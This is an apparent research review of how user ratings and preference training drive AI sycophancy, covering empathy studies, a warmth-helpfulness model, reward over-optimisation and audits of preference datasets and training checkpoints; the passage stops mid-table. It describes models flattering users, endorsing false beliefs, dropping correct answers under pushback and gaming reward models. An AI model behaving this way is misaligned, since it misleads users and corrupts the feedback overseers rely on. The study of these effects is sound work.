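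People rated the agreeable robot 3.8 out of 5 for likeability and the rude one 2.5. They scored an average of 6.6 points with the agreeable robot and 6.4 with the rude one, a difference that could easily be chance. Their motivation did not differ significantly either. A separate image-recognition program made the final guesses for both robots, so a robot's manner could affect the score only by changing how people drew. With groups of this size, an effect of about one drawing in 12 is still possible.

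Another result from the same experiment points the other way. People who perceived their robot as more agreeable tended to score higher, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that agreeableness can improve performance. A simpler explanation is that success made the robot seem nicer, because with either robot, people who drew well saw its more pleasant reactions more often. The agreeable robot raised its arms and gave a thumbs-up when it guessed correctly, and frowned when it failed. The rude robot nodded when it guessed correctly and put its hand to its face when it failed.

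This is the same dispute as the one about therapy, except that here the correlation can be compared with the results of random assignment. A researcher looking only at the ratings and scores would have concluded that agreeable robots help people do better, but the random assignment gave little evidence of this.

Other experiments are less informative because ratings of the two versions they compared did not clearly differ. In *Evaluating Efficiency and Engagement in Scripted and LLM-Enhanced Human-Robot Interactions*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2025) had 15 people move objects under the direction of a robot that used either a fixed script or a language model. The paper's summary reports higher ratings for the language model, but median likeability was the same for both versions (20 out of 25), and the small difference in trust was not significant. The two versions were about equally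 efficient.

Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, had 60 people talk to a robot or a chatbot about a woman in financial trouble, then asked how many hours they would volunteer to help her. Half the people had an agent prompted to be empathetic, and the rest had a neutral one. Tone made no clear difference to the hours offered or to how empathetic people found the agent. If anything, they found the neutral agents slightly more empathetic. Because the empathetic prompt didn't increase perceived empathy, the experiment can't show whether perceiving more empathy would have affected how much people volunteered.

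In a follow-up to the object-moving experiment, people felt more confident but did not clearly do better. Rüppel, Rudenko and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction*, asked people to put a tool in a box and analysed the results of the 21 who asked the robot at least one question. Those whose robot ran on a language model rated their confidence in their own performance at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.4 among those with the scripted robot. They rated the system's usability no differently and finished only slightly faster, if at all.

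The robot had pointed towards two boxes without making clear which one it meant, and the experiment continued whichever one people chose. Their extra confidence is therefore weak evidence that they had understood the instruction. A fluent conversation could similarly make a baker more confident in her budget, whether or not the budget is sound.

### Feeling heard by AI

Text experiments have mostly measured only whether people feel understood. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation and gave them a reply written by either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The AI replies made people feel more heard, and the AI was better at identifying their emotions.

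Outside raters then compared the replies to find out why. The AI had offered more emotional support, while the human writers had been quicker to make practical suggestions. This is a good reason to hold back advice when someone mainly wants sympathy, but the baker needs a practical suggestion. If advice generally makes people feel less heard, the sentence about the rent will lower the reply's rating for feeling heard.

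People who only read such exchanges have a similar preference. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes four experiments with 556 participants, in which readers rated AI replies to other people's personal experiences as more compassionate than human replies, including those from trained crisis-line workers. This held even when readers knew which replies came from an AI. Like paid annotators, the readers did not have the problems themselves, and nobody followed up the people who did. A crisis worker's reply may also serve purposes that a reader does not notice, such as finding out whether someone is in danger.

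### The same words with a different label

In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, people felt less heard when they believed that a reply came from an AI, whoever had written it. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in nine studies with 6,282 participants, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that a human had written theirs. Those people found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The gap was mainly due to replies that emphasized caring about the person and sharing their feelings. It was smaller for replies that mostly showed an understanding of the situation.

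This makes sense if people are partly rating the feeling and effort they think went into the words. "I feel for you" means more from someone who can feel, and a stranger who spends ten minutes on a reply has given up that time. The words were the same under both labels, so any information or advice in them was equally good. A rating that changes with the label therefore measures something besides the content of the answer.

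The label may matter less for training than these results suggest. If annotators marked down every AI answer by the same amount, the penalty would cancel out in the reward model. In practice it would cancel out only partly, because the label lowers ratings of shared feeling more than ratings of understanding. Telling annotators that they are comparing AI answers therefore has a modest advantage, since they should be a little less impressed by "my heart aches for you" than people who think a human wrote it.

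A label could also change the benefit itself, since expecting a treatment to work can help it work. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) cites a trial in which patients took an antidepressant but some believed it was an active placebo. The response rate among those who believed this was less than a third of the rate among patients who knew what they were taking.

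Hlynsson and colleagues looked for a similar effect among 263 adults in a study of a nine-week online course for social anxiety. Four groups received written feedback on their exercises about once a week. A human therapist wrote the feedback for two of these groups, and an OpenAI model wrote it for the other two, with a psychologist checking the model's messages. In each pair, one group was told the wrong source. All participants had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was placed on a waiting list.

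Before treatment, 74% of people rated the course as more credible with human feedback than with AI feedback. Once it began, neither the feedback's true source nor its label (human or AI) had a detectable effect on the working alliance or on symptoms. At the end, people with AI feedback scored an estimated 1.2 points worse on a 68-point scale of social anxiety, but the plausible range was from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. The trial was too small to show that the two were equivalent, and only about half the participants completed the final questionnaire. The labels were also not very convincing. People told that a human had written their feedback rated its source at 46.5 on average, on a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

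Among 86 people who received feedback, a stronger alliance predicted slightly lower symptoms in the next few weeks, while symptoms did not predict the later alliance. The researchers cautiously suggest that the alliance may help people improve. But people who took the course without feedback improved about as much as those who received it, and if the feedback did not reduce symptoms, good feelings about its author probably didn't either. Perhaps people who worked hard at the exercises both appreciated the feedback and got better. However, only 20 of the 44 people in the group without feedback completed the final questionnaire, so the trial may have missed a benefit of the feedback.

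### When the feeling is a good guide

Feeling understood seems most likely to predict benefit when the relationship is part of what helps. Someone whose dog has just died may mainly want an assistant to make them feel heard, and then that feeling is most of the benefit, at least that evening. In therapy the relationship is a smaller part of the treatment, but it can keep a client coming back and doing difficult tasks. In the drawing game the relationship hardly mattered, because people could sketch a pizza just as well for a robot they disliked.

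It also matters whether the person giving the rating can judge the result. Therapy clients usually notice when their anxiety eases, although their view of the therapist may improve along with it. The physics students had no such evidence about their own learning until they took the test. Even people who can judge the result may not be asked about it. Laura's users presumably knew how often they had gone for a walk, but the questions about trust and liking were about Laura.

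An assistant gets requests of all these kinds, often from the same person on the same day, and every answer has the same thumbs-up button. A thumbs-up may be fairly good evidence that a message of sympathy helped, but it is poor evidence for the bakery plan, where a correct budget matters more than emotional support, until the baker has paid the rent a few times and can tell whether the budget works.

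## Theory: when optimising a rating improves help and when it reduces it

Training on ratings pushes a model towards whatever earns a thumbs-up. Simple algebra shows that this can make answers either more helpful or less helpful, depending on how much weight the ratings give to warmth and whether the warmer answers a model could write also tend to be more helpful.

### A rating made of helpfulness and warmth

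Suppose an assistant drafts several answers to the same message, and the rating r of each draft depends on just its helpfulness h and its warmth w:

r = a·h + b·w

The weights a and b are positive. The variables h and w are in standard deviations from the average draft, so each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation, ρ (rho), is positive if warmer drafts tend to be more helpful and negative if they tend to be less helpful.

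Choosing drafts by rating can only raise helpfulness if highly rated drafts tend to be more helpful. The covariance of h and r measures this:

Cov(h, r) = a·Var(h) + b·Cov(h, w) = a + bρ

The variance of the ratings is a² + b² + 2abρ, and S is its square root, the standard deviation. If h and w jointly follow a bell curve, the average helpfulness of drafts with a given rating lies on a straight line, with a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance:

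average h at rating r = r·(a + bρ) / S²

Now let the assistant send the highest-rated of n drafts, a method known as best-of-n sampling. The winning rating will average m·S, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve (about 1.77 for 16 draws). Putting m·S in place of r gives the expected change in helpfulness compared with sending a draft at random:

change in h = m·(a + bρ) / S

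Since m and S are positive, answers become more helpful if a + bρ is above zero and less helpful if it is below zero.

Preference training follows a similar rule to best-of-n sampling, although it changes the model itself. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that ideal training changes the average of any quantity by its covariance with an exponential function of the reward. Traits that tend to accompany high reward in the original model's answers therefore become more common, whether or not anyone wanted them.

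For example, if a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, raters care somewhat more about warmth. For these values, the table gives the expected changes, in standard deviations, from choosing the best of 16 drafts.

| Correlation ρ | Change in warmth | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.62 | +1.42 |
| 0 | +1.47 | +0.98 |
| −0.67 | +1.32 | 0 |
| −0.8 | +1.34 | −0.38 |

When warmth and helpfulness are unrelated, a + bρ is 0.4 and S is about 0.72, so helpfulness rises by 1.77 × 0.4 / 0.72, or about 0.98. At a correlation of −0.8, a + bρ is −0.08 and S is about 0.37, so helpfulness falls by about 0.38. The rating rises in every row, so a developer who looked only at ratings would think all four cases had gone well.

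If helpfulness had the larger weight, a + bρ would be positive whatever the correlation, because ρ cannot go below −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach the same conclusion for very strong optimisation of a rating whose two parts jointly follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, warmth can influence ratings fairly strongly without making answers less helpful, as long as helpfulness influences them more. Without it, the conclusion can fail. In one of their examples, the rating's errors are occasionally enormous and tend to be largest where the true goal is lowest, and strong optimisation drives the goal towards its minimum.

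### Where kindness and truth conflict

The correlation ρ varies between conversations. If the baker asks for a scone recipe, a friendly opening has little to do with whether the oven temperature is right, so ρ is close to zero. If she asks what the assistant thinks of her budget, some drafts will seem warm partly because they don't mention the rent, and ρ may well be negative.

Average helpfulness can rise even when answers get worse in some conversations. Suppose ρ is 0 in 90% of conversations and −0.8 in the other 10%. With the same weights, choosing by rating raises average helpfulness by about 0.84 standard deviations, even though answers in the 10% get worse. The average would not fall until conversations with a ρ of −0.8 made up about 72% of the total. The stakes may also be higher in the conversations that get worse, since bad advice about resigning can do far more harm than a bad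 scone recipe. To notice the problem, a developer has to measure helpfulness separately in conversations where the user is mistaken or hoping for a particular answer.

The correlation also depends on what the assistant can write. If it produces only flattering answers and curt corrections, ρ is strongly negative, because every draft that mentions the rent is cold. Kind corrections would bring ρ closer to zero, and raters might well prefer them to flattery. Some conflicts between kindness and truth therefore arise because the assistant produces too few good drafts. A developer could reduce these conflicts by training the model on examples of kind corrections before using any ratings.

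### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart made a remark about monetary policy that later writers generalised: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the best-known demonstration for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they replaced human raters with a large reward model, the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling.

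As optimisation continued, the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell, even though the answers were still improving according to the smaller models. This is reward over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d·(α − β·d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones (it is the square root of the KL divergence). α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it wears off, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell.

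The model of helpfulness and warmth can't produce such a curve. Choosing from more drafts increases m but never changes the sign of a + bρ, so it only makes a gain larger or a loss worse. Gao and colleagues make the same point about a rating equal to true quality plus random noise, which is the case where ρ is zero. They think their curve turned down mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, longer answers might be better within the usual range, but a reward model that has learned to favour length will keep rewarding it after it stops helping.

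*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model has three possible answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The third has a feature that raters or the reward model overvalue (extravagant praise, say), so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Choosing the highest-reward draft of four raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84, mostly by avoiding the mediocre second answer. With more drafts, the third answer is more likely to appear and be chosen, so average quality falls to 0.76 with 16 drafts and 0.47 with 100. A trial with only a few drafts would therefore have made this reward look quite good.

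The correlation between warmth and helpfulness could change during training in a similar way. Early on, many drafts may be both rude and careless, so the warmer ones are also better. Once nearly every draft is polite and competent, the main way left to seem warmer may be to withhold bad news. A correlation measured at the start of training would then no longer hold by the end.

Optimising a rating doesn't always make answers worse for the user. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality follows one of four patterns as best-of-n selection gets stronger: it improves throughout, declines throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Much depends on how large the errors in the rating can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi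 and Hoang, 2024) shows that optimisation is more likely to backfire when a few answers have enormous errors than when all errors are moderate, because strong selection favours those few answers.

Later studies have found much the same curve with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement took many times more data than the last.

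However, more data of the same kind would not necessarily reduce flattery. In these experiments the gold score represents what raters would choose, so a fall in it means raters would like the answers less. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that raters may choose answers that only appear to do what they want, a separate problem that their experiment leaves out. If raters like the flattering answer to the baker, a perfect copy of their preferences will reward it too.

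Averaging ratings doesn't solve this either, because it doesn't remove any bias that raters share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that combining many reward models also leaves shared bias in place.

### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to users who hold a false belief. It assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores, and a training algorithm that finds the optimal trade-off between reward and staying close to the original model. Under these assumptions, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This β is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curve.

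An answer can either agree with the user's false belief or correct it. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(βr) is higher for the agreeing answers. If half of a model's answers endorse the baker's budget, half correct it, and every endorsement scores one point higher than every correction, training with β = 1 raises the share of endorsements from 50% to 73%, and β = 3 raises it to 95%. If only 1% of the original answers were endorsements, β = 1 would raise the share to just 2.7%. A model that almost never agrees with the mistake is therefore much less affected, at least when optimisation is weak.

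Under weak optimisation, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the standard reward-model formula fits the raters' choices, this difference in reward equals the average log-odds of a rater preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have the lower average reward. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1%, agreeing answers win about 54% overall. Their average log-odds of winning are still slightly negative, because the absurd answers lose by much more than the others win. A developer who only counted wins would get the direction of the effect wrong.

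Raters may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If so, the baker's own thumbs-up would be more biased than a stranger's rating.

They tested whether public reward models favour agreement. They took prompts in which the user made a mistaken suggestion or challenged the model's previous answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common as n grew, and on the others it made it less common, as the theory predicts. Averaging over all the prompts would have hidden these opposite effects.

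The size of the reward gap is less certain, because the researchers produced the two sets of responses with different instructions and did not control for length or tone. Some of the extra reward may have been for an encouraging style. If so, the developer may be able to keep the style without the agreement, as in the kind correction to the baker.

#### The reward correction

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

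λ = (1/β)·log(M₁/M₀)

M₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers and M₀ is the average among correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the bakery example the penalty is one point, which cancels the advantage of agreeing answers and keeps their share at 50%. The penalty gives the model closest to the result of ordinary training among all those that agree with the false belief no more often than the original did. It therefore interferes as little as possible with whatever else the ratings reward, including a kind manner.

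A 50% chance of endorsing a bad budget is still poor, and the correction does nothing about sycophancy from before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models already gave weight to a wrong claim in the prompt before that training, but that the tendency to drop a correct answer when a user objected mostly appeared in later training. The correction is also hard to apply, because the developer has to know that the user's belief is false and detect whether an answer agrees with it. Agreement is often only implied, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, so its practical benefit is unproven.

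### The case for trusting users' ratings

There are good reasons to take raters' fondness for warmth seriously, although the argument so far treats it mainly as a source of error. The baker's preference is evidence about her interests, because she knows things about her life that no developer does. She may have plenty of savings and be happy to run the bakery at a loss, or she may already know about the rent and just want some encouragement. Warmth is also valuable in itself, especially to someone who is lonely or grieving. And a developer that overrides ratings replaces the judgement of millions of people with its own, while having commercial interests that may differ from theirs.

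Some technical work builds this view into its definitions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues define the ideal reward as one that perfectly reflects a user's preferences. By that definition, rewarding flattery is not a mistake if the baker prefers it.

The two-factor model can accommodate this objection. Let h stand only for practical help, and let each unit of warmth be worth v units of practical help to the user. Her total benefit is then h + v·w, and choosing by rating increases it if

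(a + bρ) + v·(b + aρ) > 0

With the same weights and a correlation of −0.8, the left side is −0.08 + 0.28v, which is positive if v is above about 0.29. So if warmth is worth at least a third as much to her as practical help, she gains on balance from choosing by rating, although the practical help gets worse. If v is 1.5, the ratio of b to a, the rating matches her interests exactly.

Removing warmth from the rating would also harm some people. When ρ is zero, choosing the best of 16 drafts on helpfulness alone, rather than on the rating that includes warmth, would increase the gain in practical help from 0.98 to 1.77 standard deviations but reduce the gain in warmth from 1.47 to zero. Anyone for whom v is above about 0.53 would be worse off. Someone whose dog has just died could easily have a v that high, so a general penalty on warmth would be a bad way to protect the baker.

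For the baker herself, v is probably small, since one pleasant evening matters little compared with losing $1,000 a month. Her thumbs-up is poor evidence that she prefers comfort to the truth, because she didn't know about the missing rent when she gave it. If the developer showed her the flattering answer and the kind correction side by side, she would probably prefer the correction, and the judgement would still be hers. Respect for users' preferences is therefore often a reason to collect better-informed ratings. If she understood the problem and still wanted encouragement, the developer would have a much weaker case for overruling her.

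A developer that defers to ratings still uses its own judgement, because it decides whom to ask, when to ask them and how much weight to give the answers. The baker might rate the same advice highly tonight and badly in three months. If the developer trains on tonight's rating because it is cheaper to collect, it has decided for her which rating counts.

The objection is more persuasive when no fact is in dispute, as with the baker's decision not to tell her husband that she is spending his savings. Training an assistant to disapprove would impose its developer's moral views on her, but an assistant trained on her ratings would tend to approve of whatever she had done. Her husband also has a stake in the answer, but he would not get to rate it.

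## What preference data and training checkpoints show

In theory, preference training makes a model more sycophantic if raters tend to reward answers that agree with a user's mistake. Researchers can check whether raters do this because several large preference datasets are public. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after each stage of training. Researchers can compare these to find out when sycophancy appears.

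### Where the claim comes from

The usual evidence that human preferences teach sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. For instance, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer. The developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers then looked there for a cause.

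They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier, more empathetic or closer to the user's own beliefs. Each comparison φ was 1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if answer B did, and 0 for a tie. The researchers then fitted a weight α to each feature:

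P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

This is the standard reward-model formula, with the gap in reward replaced by a weighted sum of features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices the researchers had held back, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data (72%). The 23 features therefore capture most of what that reward model learned.

When two answers differed in only one feature, that difference changed the chance of a crowdworker preferring one of them by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Crowdworkers also favored truthful answers.

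The weakness of this analysis is that GPT-4 judged which answer agreed more with the user, but not whether the user was right, and agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Including truthfulness as a separate feature should reduce this problem, but only to the extent that GPT-4 could tell which answer was more truthful.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 by having it choose the best of up to 32 drafts from an earlier model. This reduced one form of sycophancy, repeating a user's mistakes. But the chosen answers were still more sycophantic than those it chose when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise arguments because the user liked them and to go along with a user who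 named the wrong author of a poem.

Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences are only part of the cause and that earlier stages of training probably contribute too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* points out that later papers often repeated the preference explanation without testing those earlier stages.

### Convincing falsehoods and curt truths

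In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that you must wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person. For each one, they prepared three replies to a user who believed it: a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right"; a correction with an explanation; and a persuasive paragraph agreeing with the misconception. To make the last one convincing, they told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

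The Claude 2 reward model scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This comparison sets a polished paragraph against a single short sentence, so the model may have been rewarding detail as much as agreement. The falsehood usually scored below the explained correction, although it scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The baker's three answers could easily rank in a similar way, with flattery above the curt correction but below a kind correction that explains the problem with the rent.

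Five crowdworkers then judged each pair, choosing between the falsehood and the explained correction. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had told them not to look anything up, so some probably couldn't tell which paragraph was right. Choosing a falsehood by mistake is different from preferring comfort to truth, but both push training towards falsehood.

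The crowdworkers did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make their judgements more reliable. A user who believed a falsehood might therefore choose it more often. But the falsehoods were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had designed them to deceive. The researchers also warn that a few of the supposed misconceptions may be true.

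### How confidence hides errors

Raters can miss errors even when an answer involves no elaborate deception. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer in different styles, including a cautious, uncertain one and an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked each answer for factual errors. The three researchers also checked 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

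| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' percentages are rough because the 300 answers covered five styles, and the researchers acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. Still, the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to attribute to a small sample.

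A separate group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score, and more assertive answers tended to score higher (correlation 0.68). In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. Training on ratings like these would reward a model for sounding confident, even when it was wrong.

Assertiveness is closer to seeming competent than to seeming warm, but flattery is often both assertive and warm. "Your numbers are solid, go for it" is friendly and confident, while the correct reply, "I may be misreading this, but I can't see the rent", is hesitant. A correction may therefore need to be firm about the missing rent as well as gentle with the baker.

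### An audit that checks the user's claim

Some sycophancy involves no checkable fact. Cheng and colleagues built the ELEPHANT benchmark to measure social sycophancy, in which a model goes too far to protect users' desired self-image. It tests whether answers validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a questionable premise. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Cheng's team also examined four preference datasets and found social sycophancy significantly more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, though the differences were small.

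A small difference like this is hard to interpret because people often deserve some validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement using an LLM judge.

The judge first lists the claims a user makes and labels each one as, for example, valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or unverifiable. Claims based on faith or values have their own label, so the judge need not call them true or false. It then rates the answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). A neutral reply scores 3, and one that leaves out a relevant concern scores 4. Finally, the judge combines the labels and the rating, and flags inappropriate agreement if the answer fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

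The flattering answer to the baker would score 6 and get a flag. If her budget had included the rent, the same congratulations would still score 6 but wouldn't get a flag. A reply that helped her write a resignation letter could also get a flag, even if it never said her plan was sound.

The judge probably overstates how common inappropriate agreement is. On the 299 examples that people also labelled, it disagreed with the majority 24 times, each time by flagging an answer that the majority had not. The results also depend on which language model is used as the judge. Three models given the same instructions flagged between 31% and 42% of the same set of answers, and any two of them matched on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or whether the two tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. But all three rated the preferred answers as more agreeable on average in every dataset, so the direction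 of the results is more reliable than their size.

The researchers applied the judge to 41,783 conversations from the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. In Community Alignment, people from five countries choose among four answers, so the researchers split each choice into pairs to make the datasets comparable.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
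|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

The last column compares how often only the preferred answer was flagged with how often only the rejected one was. The difference is much smaller than the gap in agreeability, partly because in most pairs both answers were flagged or neither was, and partly because much of the agreement people preferred was appropriate. For example, on valid factual claims, preferred answers were more agreeable by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

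Raters also disliked unfair criticism. In 6.3% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the rejected answer wrongly challenged a sound claim, while in 2.2% only the preferred answer did. This gap of about four points is twice the gap for inappropriate agreement. Some of raters' apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

This weakens the idea that people simply reward flattery, but a reward model could still learn to reward it. If most of the agreement in a dataset is deserved, the easiest pattern to learn may be that agreement gets a high score. The model could then reward agreement with the baker's faulty budget because so many other users were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest rebalancing the data. They trained a model using LLM judges and written rubrics, but did not train one on the human choices they audited.

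### Who rates the answers, and how

The average gaps in agreeability hide large differences between kinds of claim. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, such as that a friend deserves public humiliation for cancelling dinner, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters clearly tended to prefer the answer that took the user's side, while Community Alignment's raters had a slight preference for the less agreeable one.

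The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers reported only results based on more than 100 comparisons, and a gap like the one in Chatbot Arena would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way if it came from barely more than 100. Even so, a difference of more than 25 points between two datasets is a good reason not to treat "human preferences" as uniform.

One plausible explanation is that people judge an answer differently when it concerns them. Chatbot Arena's voters rated replies to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only had to imagine being the user. Community Alignment's raters took part in a project designed to study different values, which may have encouraged them to consider other people's views. This explanation would fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts.

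The effect of the stakes points in the same direction. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in agreeability rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Perhaps real users want reassurance most when they have something to lose, while a crowdworker imagining the same situation can more easily prefer caution. This is speculative, because nobody randomly assigned people to the two roles.

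The datasets also differ in what the conversations contain and how answers are paired. About 37% of the Community Alignment conversations contained claims about the user's character or abilities, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models, while in Community Alignment the two answers were equally agreeable in about 70% of pairs, which gave raters less opportunity to choose the more agreeable one. Excluding such ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in about 59% of pairs in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in 52% in Community Alignment. Ties therefore explain only part of the difference between the datasets.

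Community Alignment's raters also sometimes favored false agreement. Raters in the United States preferred answers that were 10.1 points more agreeable when users made invalid factual claims, but 14.2 points less agreeable when users made contested claims about themselves. Each result comes from only about 100 of the original four-way choices, so both are rough. But they suggest that the same people can reject flattery about someone's character and still miss a factual mistake.

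The user's attitude also mattered. When Chatbot Arena users made valid claims and seemed closed to disagreement, the gap was 21.8 points. When they made invalid claims but seemed open to criticism, it was −3.5, so they slightly favoured answers that challenged them. The baker may therefore well prefer the answer that mentions the rent if she wants to know what could go wrong, but she may not if she has already announced her resignation.

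### Following open models through training

Preference data shows what raters reward, but not how much those rewards contribute to a finished model's sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested this on three small models whose developers had published checkpoints and most of the training data: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The researchers ran three kinds of test on each checkpoint.

In the factual test, SycEval, a model answers a mathematical or medical question and the user then pushes back, first with a simple objection and later with arguments and citations. The score is how often the model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one. In the opinion test, the user describes their background and beliefs and asks the model to choose between two positions. A score of 50% means the model agrees with the user no more often than chance. The social test, ELEPHANT, includes requests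 for advice and posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Higher scores mean more sycophancy on all three tests.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
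| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
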